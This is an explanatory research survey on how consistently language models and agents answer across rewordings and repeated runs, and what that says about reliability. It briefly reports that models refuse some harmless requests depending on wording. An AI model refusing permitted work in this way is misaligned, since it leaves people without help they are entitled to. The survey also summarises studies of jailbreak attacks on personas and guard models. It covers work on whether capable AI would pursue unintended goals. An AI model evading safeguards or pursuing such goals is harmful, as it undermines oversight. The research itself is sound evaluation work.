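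*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) offers guarantees for models that accept both images and text, but only against changes to the image. It concludes that a meaningful guarantee for text will need new concepts.

### When a model ignores too much

The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. A paraphrase can replace nearly every word of a notice without changing what it means, while a single word can reverse it:

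- "Swimming is permitted below the bridge."
- "Swimming is prohibited below the bridge."

Suppose two notices differ by one word, and one allows swimming while the other forbids it. A model asked whether people may swim there should answer "yes" for the first notice and "no" for the second. If a certificate guarantees the same answer after any one-word change, the model must be wrong about one of the notices. The robust-error equation would count that wrong answer as correct.

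A model shows excessive invariance when it ignores a change that alters the right answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed that they could change the content that determined almost any image's category without changing the network's internal activations. The same kinds of network were also too sensitive to irrelevant changes, so a model can have both faults. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen reported that training classifiers to resist small changes made them more vulnerable to changes that altered the right answer.

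*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) demonstrated the problem using a certified classifier of handwritten digits. The certificate guaranteed that it would classify 87% of the test images correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers altered 50 images by hand within this limit so that they looked like different digits. The classifier's labels matched those of human judges on only 12% of them. On 100 images altered by a program, the classifier kept its original label for 96%, but its labels matched the judges' for only 63%. The proof was correct, but it covered some changes that turned one digit into another.

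When a program had changed an image enough that people saw a different digit, a network with no defence agreed with those people 51% of the time, while a network designed to be robust agreed only 8% of the time.

One remedy would be a measure of distance that always places inputs with the same right answer closer together than inputs with different right answers. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With the swimming notices, for example, a system has to understand the words before it can tell which changes to ignore.

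In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found the same trade-off in text. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. During robust training, they randomly replaced words with synonyms. They then attacked the models by swapping in synonyms, which should leave the answer unchanged, and antonyms, which should usually change it. An antonym attack succeeds if the model keeps its old answer.

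| % | Ordinary accuracy | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT, trained with synonyms | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| BERT, trained with both | 84.7 | 25.7 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa, trained with synonyms | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa, trained with both | 87.4 | 27.5 | 33.0 |

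Training with synonyms made both models more robust to synonym attacks but less robust to antonym attacks. BERT's ordinary accuracy barely changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the trade-off. Training with both synonyms and antonyms reduced both kinds of failure compared with ordinary training, but protected less against synonym attacks than training with synonyms alone. The failure rates for antonym attacks are somewhat too high, because an antonym does not always change the right answer.

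Current models can give the same answer after a meaningful change to the question, such as the addition of "not", even if they weren't trained for robustness. Yoon and colleagues reduced these failures in open-weight models by training them to move further from their original answer when they had been more confident in it.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes a similar problem in models whose weights were edited to change a fact. After a model was edited to give English as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, it also predicted "English" with very high confidence as the next word after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". Tests of editing methods usually leave out negated questions, so they miss this problem.

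A model that refuses everything is the extreme case of excessive invariance in refusals. No jailbreak would work on it, but it would be useless. Real models sometimes refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) found that a model may refuse one wording of a harmless request and accept another. Stricter models were not always less consistent, so the overall rate of false refusals doesn't show how consistent a model is.

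### Does stability under rewording predict resistance to attack?

Consistency may help protect against adversarial inputs, since a model that recognises the same request in many ordinary wordings may also recognise it in a disguised one. However, tests of rewording sample typical inputs rather than the unusual ones an attacker looks for.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured both consistency and adversarial robustness in the same models and tested whether one predicts the other. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest adversarial robustness as a topic for future work and warn that their conclusions may not extend to strong attacks.

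Whether consistency protects against adversarial inputs may depend on the attack. *EVALOOOP* (2025) reports that the models that did best differed across three kinds of attack on programming prompts, so consistency might be linked to robustness against one attack but not another. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) similarly found that its ranking of perturbations depended on the measure and only partly matched across models.

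A model's performance on ordinary paraphrases may also be a poor guide to its performance on the worst one. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) notes that earlier methods could hardly identify a model's worst wording in advance. Its own indicator was the distance between a paraphrase and the original in a numerical representation of meaning, which had a correlation of only 0.36 with the loss of performance.

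A model can behave consistently and still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) examines how giving a model a persona affects its resistance to jailbreaks. For a given model and attack, the effects of personality traits stayed much the same when the researchers reworded the trait descriptions, but the effects differed between models and between attacks. Stability under rewording therefore did not mean that a persona was safe.

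Other attacks are sensitive to wording. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested four models with arguments designed to make them abandon a position. Whether a model abandoned its position was only moderately consistent across three phrasings of the same argument.

Guard models, which screen requests or replies for harmful content, are sensitive to wording too. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that even leading guard models often gave different verdicts on paraphrases with the same meaning. Training them to agree across paraphrases made them more consistent, but the researchers left it to future work to combine this with adversarial training.

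Differences in general ability could also distort a comparison between models. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that more capable small models were better at refusing openly harmful requests but more vulnerable to some disguised ones.

The most direct evidence that consistency can protect a model comes from training. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer a disguised request as they would answer the plain one, and jailbreaks succeeded less often (*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*). But these models were trained specifically to ignore the disguise, so the result doesn't show that a model whose answers are stable under ordinary rewording will resist an attack.

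## Do more capable models become more consistent?

A model that answered every question correctly, on every run and in every wording, would also be perfectly consistent. Current models fall well short of that on long tasks, and three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models become more consistent as they improve. One found that consistency rises almost in step with accuracy, a second that two years of progress barely improved reliability, and a third that larger models' errors are sometimes more erratic than those of smaller models. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured.

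### Short questions with one right answer

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, who found that errors on film reviews cluster on the same inputs, ran the same test on five other sets of questions. They took 100 questions from each set and counted a model as consistent on a question only if its answers to all 24 versions of the prompt matched. On average, the nine models were consistent on 97% of the film reviews, the easiest set, and 45% of the questions from GPQA, the hardest.

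Across 54 pairs of model and question set, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency, so the results lay close to a straight line. An extra 10 points of accuracy was associated with about 10.5 more points of consistency. The researchers conclude that robustness emerges by itself once a model masters a task, and that robustness may deserve less separate study.

As with the film reviews, models were far more consistent on every set of questions than they would have been if their errors were independent across versions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, their consistency averaged 63 points above this random baseline.

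The baseline is easy to beat, though, because some questions are harder than others. Weak models' mistakes are concentrated on certain questions too.

The 92.4% figure also combines differences between models with differences between sets of questions. On the film reviews, all nine models were within two points of each other. The close fit may mainly show that any given model is more consistent on easy questions than on hard ones, rather than that better models are more consistent.

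Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in consistency. On BoolQ, OpenAI's open-weight models GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%. On MMLU, their accuracy differed by 6 points and their consistency by 40%.

The study did not test closed models because of the cost, but it did reanalyse ToRR, an existing benchmark of questions about tables, which has results for older closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models were again more stable on the easier datasets. But on FinQA, a hard set of financial questions, the most stable of the 14 models, Llama 3.1 8B, was also the least accurate, with 63% stability and 4% accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate, had 59% stability and 47% accuracy. The published scores for all 14 models give a correlation of about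 −0.1 between accuracy and stability. ToRR measures how much a model's score on a question varies, so a model that fails every time counts as perfectly stable.

### Running an agent five times

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, which require web research and work with files, and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in the original tau-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The temperature was zero wherever the provider allowed it, so most of the variation had to come from other sources, such as rounding differences on busy servers.

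If an agent succeeds on task t in a share p_t of its runs, its outcome consistency over T tasks is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p_t − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, because the outcome never changes. A task with a success rate of 0.8 contributes (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and one with a rate of 0.5 contributes 0.

A score of 0.36 is better than it sounds, because it means that two separate runs have the same outcome 68% of the time. The probability that they match is p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. Outcome consistency is twice this probability minus 1, so it is 0 when p is 0.5, as in a coin toss.

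Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months in which these models came out, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on tau-bench and almost none on GAIA. The reliability score combines consistency, robustness and how well the agent's stated confidence predicted its success. Outcome consistency generally stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

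Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs diverge more. The agents did tend to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Another possible explanation is that smaller models fail more consistently. The researchers think such failures probably explain why some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks than on its easier ones.

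They also reworded the instructions and divided each agent's accuracy on the new versions by its accuracy on the originals. This ratio varied widely between models. Most recent models lost little accuracy on tau-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA, perhaps because an agent that reads a research question slightly differently can start a different search and build every later step on it. Simulated technical faults, such as tools that timed out, did much less harm. Because the ratio compares averages, it doesn't show when newly failed tasks are offset by newly solved ones.

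Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately from capability because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway, but only for a model that never makes mistakes, and they say current agents are far from that point.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks and succeed 80% of the time. Agent A always succeeds on eight of the tasks and always fails on the other two. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task.

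| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| At least one success in five runs (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Success in all five runs (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |

The last two rows are examples of pass@k and pass^k. As *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) explains, pass@k comes from tests of programming and counts a task if at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k comes from tau-bench and requires all k to succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

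pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ

Success in at least one of k repeated runs corresponds to accuracy on any wording of a question, and success in all k runs corresponds to accuracy on every wording. Both scores depend on k, just as accuracy across wordings depends on the number of paraphrases, so a result means little unless k is reported.

Which agent is better depends on the job. A programmer who can test an agent's code would prefer B, because it will almost certainly produce a working version within five attempts. An airline that lets an agent issue refunds without supervision would prefer A, because staff can learn which two tasks to handle themselves. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that average accuracy measures only capability, and recommends also reporting how often an agent succeeds on all k attempts.

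### How much of the error is random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied only models' errors. They wanted to know whether a very capable AI would fail by steadily pursuing a goal its developers did not intend, or by behaving erratically. A model pursuing an unintended goal would make the same errors every time, while an erratic one would make different errors.

They split a model's error into two parts:

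error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average behaviour and the right answer. Variance is how much individual runs scatter around that average. The calculation is simplest for the programming tasks, where each piece of code either passes a test (1) or fails it (0). If the model passes in a share p of its runs, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). With p = 0.6, the error is 0.4, of which 0.16 comes from bias and 0.24 from variance.

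Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, here 0.24 / 0.4, or 60%. It is 0% if a model makes the same errors on every run and 100% if its errors have no consistent part. For a set of questions, the researchers divided the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. In most experiments, they collected at least 30 answers per question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula based on logarithms.

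When models reasoned for longer, a larger share of their error was random. This held for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Models reason longer about harder questions, so answers to the same question were also compared. Those with more reasoning than usual had a larger random share of error than those with less, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Giving models a larger reasoning budget usually reduced the random share slightly.

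Model size had mixed effects. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy MMLU questions became less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, although the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 did not. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained very small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks ended up closer to the target, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance.

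Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to remove incoherence, and that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

### Objections to error-incoherence

The paper drew criticism within weeks. The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the paper and the publicity around it switch between a technical definition of incoherence and its ordinary meaning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the results also fit an explanation unrelated to the models tested. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

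A critic also described a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is random, and asked whether that means it won't coherently pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, answered that this would be a much better position to be in, and that measured trends predict the behaviour of very capable systems better than thought experiments do. This is a fair defence of taking measurements, but it doesn't explain what a rising share of random error means when the total error is falling.

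*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) found a more specific problem in the multiple-choice results. The formula used for them averages the logarithms of probabilities, and when each answer is a single letter, this average puts almost all its weight on the most common letter. If that letter is right, the bias is close to zero and the formula treats all the remaining error as variance, however rare it is. Graham and colleagues ran the original code on invented answers to a question with three options. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, the highest possible incoherence. One that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125, and one that chose each option three times scored 0.940.

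Four other measures of inconsistency were then computed from the original data: the entropy of the answers, how often two answers to a question disagreed, how often an answer differed from the model's most common one, and how often a model got a question wrong that it usually got right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same was true on GPQA. By these measures, the larger models were more consistent even on hard questions.

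### The same model under different measures

The simpler formula for programming tasks has a milder version of the same problem. The variance divided by the error is p(1 − p) / (1 − p), which is just p. For a single test, error-incoherence is therefore the same number as the pass rate, and it has to rise as the model improves. The table applies several measures to a model that gets better at one task:

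| Success rate | 20% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Squared bias | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Error-incoherence | 20% | 60% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Success in all five runs | 0.03% | 8% | 59% |

When a model's success rate rises from 60% to 90%, the variance falls from 0.24 to 0.09. The error falls faster, from 0.40 to 0.10, so the random share of the error rises from 60% to 90%. Outcome consistency, which is 1 minus four times the variance, rises from 0.04 to 0.64. The same runs would therefore correctly show the model becoming less coherent on Hägele and colleagues' measure and more consistent on Rabanser and colleagues' measure.

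The variance in a model's outcomes is greatest at a success rate of 50%. Raising the success rate from 20% to 60% therefore makes outcomes less consistent, since a model that usually fails is fairly predictable. An improving model can become less consistent on tasks it is only starting to solve and more consistent on tasks it has nearly mastered. That would explain why consistency tracks accuracy so closely on film reviews, and why a small model can appear more consistent than a large one on hard tasks.

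Average accuracy can rise without any fall in outcome consistency if a model goes straight from never solving some tasks to always solving them. Rabanser and colleagues looked for a dip in consistency at GAIA's middle level of difficulty, but for most models, consistency rose or fell steadily from the easiest level to the hardest.

Error-incoherence is still useful for comparing models with similar accuracy. It would be 0% for Agent A, whose failures are always the same, and 80% for Agent B. The objection also applies less to the finding about longer reasoning than to the finding about model size, because the longer and shorter answers were about equally accurate. But the finding doesn't show that longer reasoning causes incoherence, since a model may reason for longer on runs that have already gone wrong.

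Small chances of error also add up over a long task, as they do over a long text. Suppose a model chooses the right step 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes. It will complete a 50-step task successfully in 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of runs. The model would score as highly consistent on a test of single steps, but its outcome consistency on the whole task would be only about 0.04.

### Recent models on clear questions

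Recent models seldom contradict themselves on clear-cut questions. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions on which a coherent model should have a settled view, such as whether someone who has had four beers is fine to drive home. They asked each model every question 20 times, then had Claude Opus 4.8 group the replies, separating those that one speaker could not sincerely hold together. Depending on the model, all 20 replies were compatible on 71–94% of questions. The 16 mainstream models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and older ones such as GPT-4o.

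The researchers designed the test to flag only glaring contradictions, so they do not take the results as proof that these models are coherent. The results do suggest that some of the inconsistency in other studies comes from questions that are ambiguous or on which a model has no preference. The researchers also tested versions of GPT-4.1 that had received extra training on narrow material, such as insecure code. Most of these versions did about as well as the original at school mathematics, a sign that their general ability was intact, but all the ones trained only on narrow material contradicted themselves more.

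Some practical tasks are nearly as stable. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), where agents extracted technical data from datasheets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 got all 25 items right in every repeat. An open-weight Qwen model kept the same verdict on only 13 items because of a fault in the software running it. With reasoning turned off to avoid the fault, it got 24 or 25 items right each time.

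### Recent models on long tasks

The best models still differ on longer tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 office and customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Software checked whether the right records had changed and nothing else had.

| | Average success | Success in all 20 runs |
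|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same average, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on more than twice as many tasks. On the tasks that each model did not solve every time, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about 22% of runs and Kimi-K3 in about 48%. GPT-6 Astra was therefore closer to Agent A, since it did some tasks reliably and mostly failed the others. Kimi-K3 was closer to having an even chance of success on most tasks, and it solved 93.9% of them at least once.

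Newer models were not always more accurate here. GPT-5.4 averaged 65.4%, well above the newer GPT-6 Astra, so release date is a poor guide to how capable a model is at a particular kind of work.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) found a similar contrast between two of the strongest models on programming tasks in unfamiliar code. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Over five runs, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Its scores on a given task also varied less, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points compared with 13.6.

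Claude Fable 5.1's scores on individual tasks varied more than any other model's, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. But its overall score was the most stable, moving by only about 0.4 points between runs, because good and bad results on different tasks cancelled out. Repeating the whole benchmark and comparing the totals would therefore have made the model look more reliable than it was on individual tasks.

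*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated tasks from an existing benchmark and also found that gains and losses offset each other. Tasks with a recorded success tended to go worse the next time and those with a recorded failure tended to go better, so average scores barely moved. Half of the 24 tasks that succeeded at least once in five runs also failed at least once. Under identical conditions, scores varied on anywhere from 18% of tasks for one model to 46% for another, so the instability did not come from the tasks alone.

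A model's consistency also varies with the kind of task. In *DMAIC-Bench*, which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash was less reliable when it should have stopped than when it should have gone ahead, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse. On the 18 tasks where the right decision was to divert to a different course, GLM-5.3-Flash failed all three attempts every time, so the gap between its pass@3 and pass^3 was zero, the same as for an agent that never fails.

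## Does agreement mean that an answer is right?

An agent that fails every attempt at a task is perfectly consistent on it, so agreement alone can't show that the attempts succeeded. Developers and researchers still treat agreement as evidence, because it is easy to measure and needs no answer key. They return a model's most common answer, distrust answers that change from sample to sample, and ask models to check their own work, but all three practices fail when a model repeats its mistake.

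### Majority voting

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei et al., 2022) introduced majority voting for questions that a model answers by reasoning step by step. The model writes several solutions, and each final answer counts as one vote. In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, in different ways.

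Wang and colleagues expected correct solutions to reach the same answer more often than wrong ones. Voting over 40 samples per question raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. Accuracy was also higher when more of the samples agreed, so they suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure.

The arithmetic is simple for a question with two possible answers. If each sample is right with probability p, the majority of three samples is right with probability

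p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three independent samples are each right with probability p, the probability that at least two are right is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). With p = 0.6, this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. With p = 0.4, it is 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352. Voting makes the more common outcome more likely, whether or not it is right, as it also does when used to defend against jailbreaks.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can work even if only 30% of samples are right, provided the wrong answers are scattered. With enough samples, the right answer will win if seven wrong answers have a probability of 0.1 each, but it will lose to a single wrong answer with a probability of 0.4.

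A model's average accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether voting will help. The table shows three invented models answering questions with two options:

| Chance that a sample is right | One sample | Three votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 64.8% | 100% |
| 80% on half the questions, 40% on the rest | 60% | 62.4% | 50% |
| 40% on every question | 40% | 35.2% | 0% |

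The second model is more accurate with three votes than with one, but less accurate with very many, because it then gets every question in the harder half wrong.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often voting does harm on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Two small models without extended reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B, answered each question at least 64 times. Voting over 64 samples was less likely than a single sample to give the right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

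Both results can hold because the losses are mostly small and a few gains are large. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 10% of samples and nearly always picks the same wrong option otherwise. Voting lowers its accuracy on that question from 10% to nearly zero. On another question, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong options 20% of the time. With enough votes, its accuracy there rises to nearly 100%, and this gain of about 60 points offsets six losses of 10 points.

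High agreement was also a poor sign of correctness for these models. On the questions where their samples agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time.

### Voting with reasoning models

Reasoning makes a model's errors rarer but more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3 8B and 32B, each with reasoning on and off, which doesn't change the weights. Each version answered each of 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times. Althoubi then calculated pairwise agreement among wrong answers, which is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match.

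Reasoning raised this figure for both models on all five benchmarks. For Qwen3 32B, it rose from 30% to 49% on MATH-500 and from 61% to 74% on GPQA Diamond. The versions with and without reasoning get different questions wrong, which could distort the comparison, but the pattern held on questions where both versions had made at least two errors.

Reasoning also left fewer questions on which voting could go wrong. The average share of questions with fewer than half the samples right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples added 1.1 points for models with reasoning and 3.5 points for models without it. The reasoning models had started much closer to 100%, so voting closed about a quarter of the remaining gap in both groups.

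That gap is tiny for a strong model on an easy benchmark. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 from 98% to 99.6%, at about 15 times the cost. This removed four fifths of the errors, but that is at most eight of the benchmark's 500 questions. Loo also had a second model choose the answer instead of counting votes. Voting can still help reasoning models on hard questions, where their first answer is less often right. Outside MATH-500, voting closed 16% of the gap for Althoubi's reasoning models and 9% for the other models.

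Giving more weight to confident votes does not seem to help. Althoubi tried seven such methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations reliably beat an unweighted vote. Bahuguna's results suggest why. Even when a sample from Qwen2.5 7B disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically gave the letter it chose at least 700 million times the probability of the next option. The reasoning before the letter has almost settled the answer by then, so the probability shows which answer the reasoning reached and can be just as high when that answer is wrong.

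### Detecting invented facts through disagreement

A model that makes up a date may make up a different one next time, whereas it will usually repeat a date it knows. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built a detector on this idea. In its simpler version, it works as follows:

1. The model answers a question ten times at a temperature of 1.
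2. A language model judges whether one answer implies another and the other way round. If both hold, the answers go into the same group, so "the Caspian Sea" and "It ends in the Caspian" count as one answer.
3. The software finds the share of answers in each group, p_c, and calculates the semantic entropy, H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c.

This is the formula for uncertainty about the next token, applied to meanings instead of tokens. Here are three invented sets of answers to "Which sea does the Volga flow into?"

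| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Caspian ten times, in ten different wordings | 0 bits | Right |
| Caspian seven times, Black Sea twice, Aral Sea once | 1.16 bits | Right |
| Black Sea ten times | 0 bits | Wrong |

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of model and task, using models that are now old. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, semantic entropy ranked them correctly 79% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Entropy based on exact wording was less accurate, at 69%, because it counts differences in phrasing as uncertainty.

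The grouping step can separate answers that agree. One model, when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The software put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely invention.

Longer texts need an extra step because two biographies of the same person may simply mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, also relies on repeated samples. If a model knows a fact, its samples should agree on it, so points where they differ are probably invented.

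These methods are designed to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data. The third row of the table shows such a case.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors directly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error self-consistent if a model's greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples, at a temperature of 0.5, all meant the same thing. For clarity, this report calls these "repeated errors". The researchers counted repeated errors in nine open-weight Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

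Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore make up more of the mistakes as models grow, and a detector that relies on disagreement can catch a smaller proportion of them.

On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy rated right answers as more certain than wrong ones 88% of the time when the wrong answers varied between samples, but only 46% of the time when the model repeated the same error. Much of this gap follows from how semantic entropy is defined. If every sample means the same thing, semantic entropy should be zero, its lowest possible value, so no right answer can look more certain than an error repeated in every sample.

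The definition doesn't explain why other detectors also did worse. The score for asking the model whether its answer was true fell from 76% to 63%, and the score for a probe trained on its activations fell from 92% to 79%. Repeated errors seem to resemble correct answers inside the network as well as in the output, though the probe still did much better than chance.

### When a model checks its own answers

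Asking a model to check its own answers is of little use if its verdicts contradict them, as early chatbots' verdicts often did. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (Li, Shrivastava et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4's verdicts matched its answers 75.8% of the time and GPT-3.5's 79.1%, compared with 50% for random verdicts. GPT-4's verdicts matched its answers 95.3% of the time on trivia questions but only 62.0% on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to change one number to reach a given total.

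Using a model to check its own answers would be more predictable if its judgments as a checker agreed better with the answers it gives. That agreement would not show that an answer was right, since a model may approve its own mistake.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, go further and argue that more consistent models are also more prone to mistakes. They tested ten models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each test, the model first named the concept behind a benchmark question, such as Bayes' rule or a heart attack. It then produced something with a specified property and, in a separate prompt, had to confirm that property through a verdict or an answer. The 12 paired tests were of three kinds:

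- In two tests, the model changed a multiple-choice question so that a different option became correct, then answered the new question.
- In four tests, it wrote an answer with sound, faulty or incomplete reasoning, then judged the answer and the reasoning.
- In six tests, it listed examples, non-examples or properties of the concept, then checked them.

The tests covered 491 concepts from five benchmarks and produced 3,951 results. Mancoridis and Hitzig left out questions for which the model could not name a concept, and multiple-choice questions it had originally answered wrongly. The scores therefore mostly cover material the models could already handle.

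Guessing produces agreement more often on a yes-or-no verdict than on a choice among five options, so each score was corrected with the same formula as Cohen's kappa, which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. Models recognised their own deliberately faulty reasoning 79% of the time, a corrected score of 0.58. They recognised their own deliberately incomplete reasoning only 46% of the time, a corrected score of −0.08, which is slightly worse than guessing.

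Here, though, the agreement expected by chance is based on the test's format (50% for a yes-or-no verdict) and is not adjusted for a model's habits. In ten of the 12 tests, the consistent verdict is always "yes", so a model that said yes to everything would get a perfect score on all ten. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by varying which verdict was consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to agree.

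### Consistency and medical mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether consistent models are safer, using 215 mistakes that clinicians had confirmed in conversations between patients and AI doctors. In one conversation, a patient with heart disease mentions chest tightness. The model focuses on anxiety and recommends emergency care only if the symptoms get worse.

For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, they calculated Y, the share of the related mistakes that the model repeated. A mistake that involved several concepts was split evenly among them. They then fitted the equation

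log(Y / (1 − Y)) = β₀ + β₁A + β₂C

to the expected value of Y, where A is the model's accuracy on medical exam questions about the concept and C is its average corrected consistency. Including A matters because a model that knows more medicine might differ in both consistency and mistakes.

Across 440 pairs of model and concept, β₂ was 1.116, so more consistent models repeated more mistakes. If one model repeats half of the mistakes, a model with the same exam accuracy and a C 0.2 higher would be expected to repeat about 56%.

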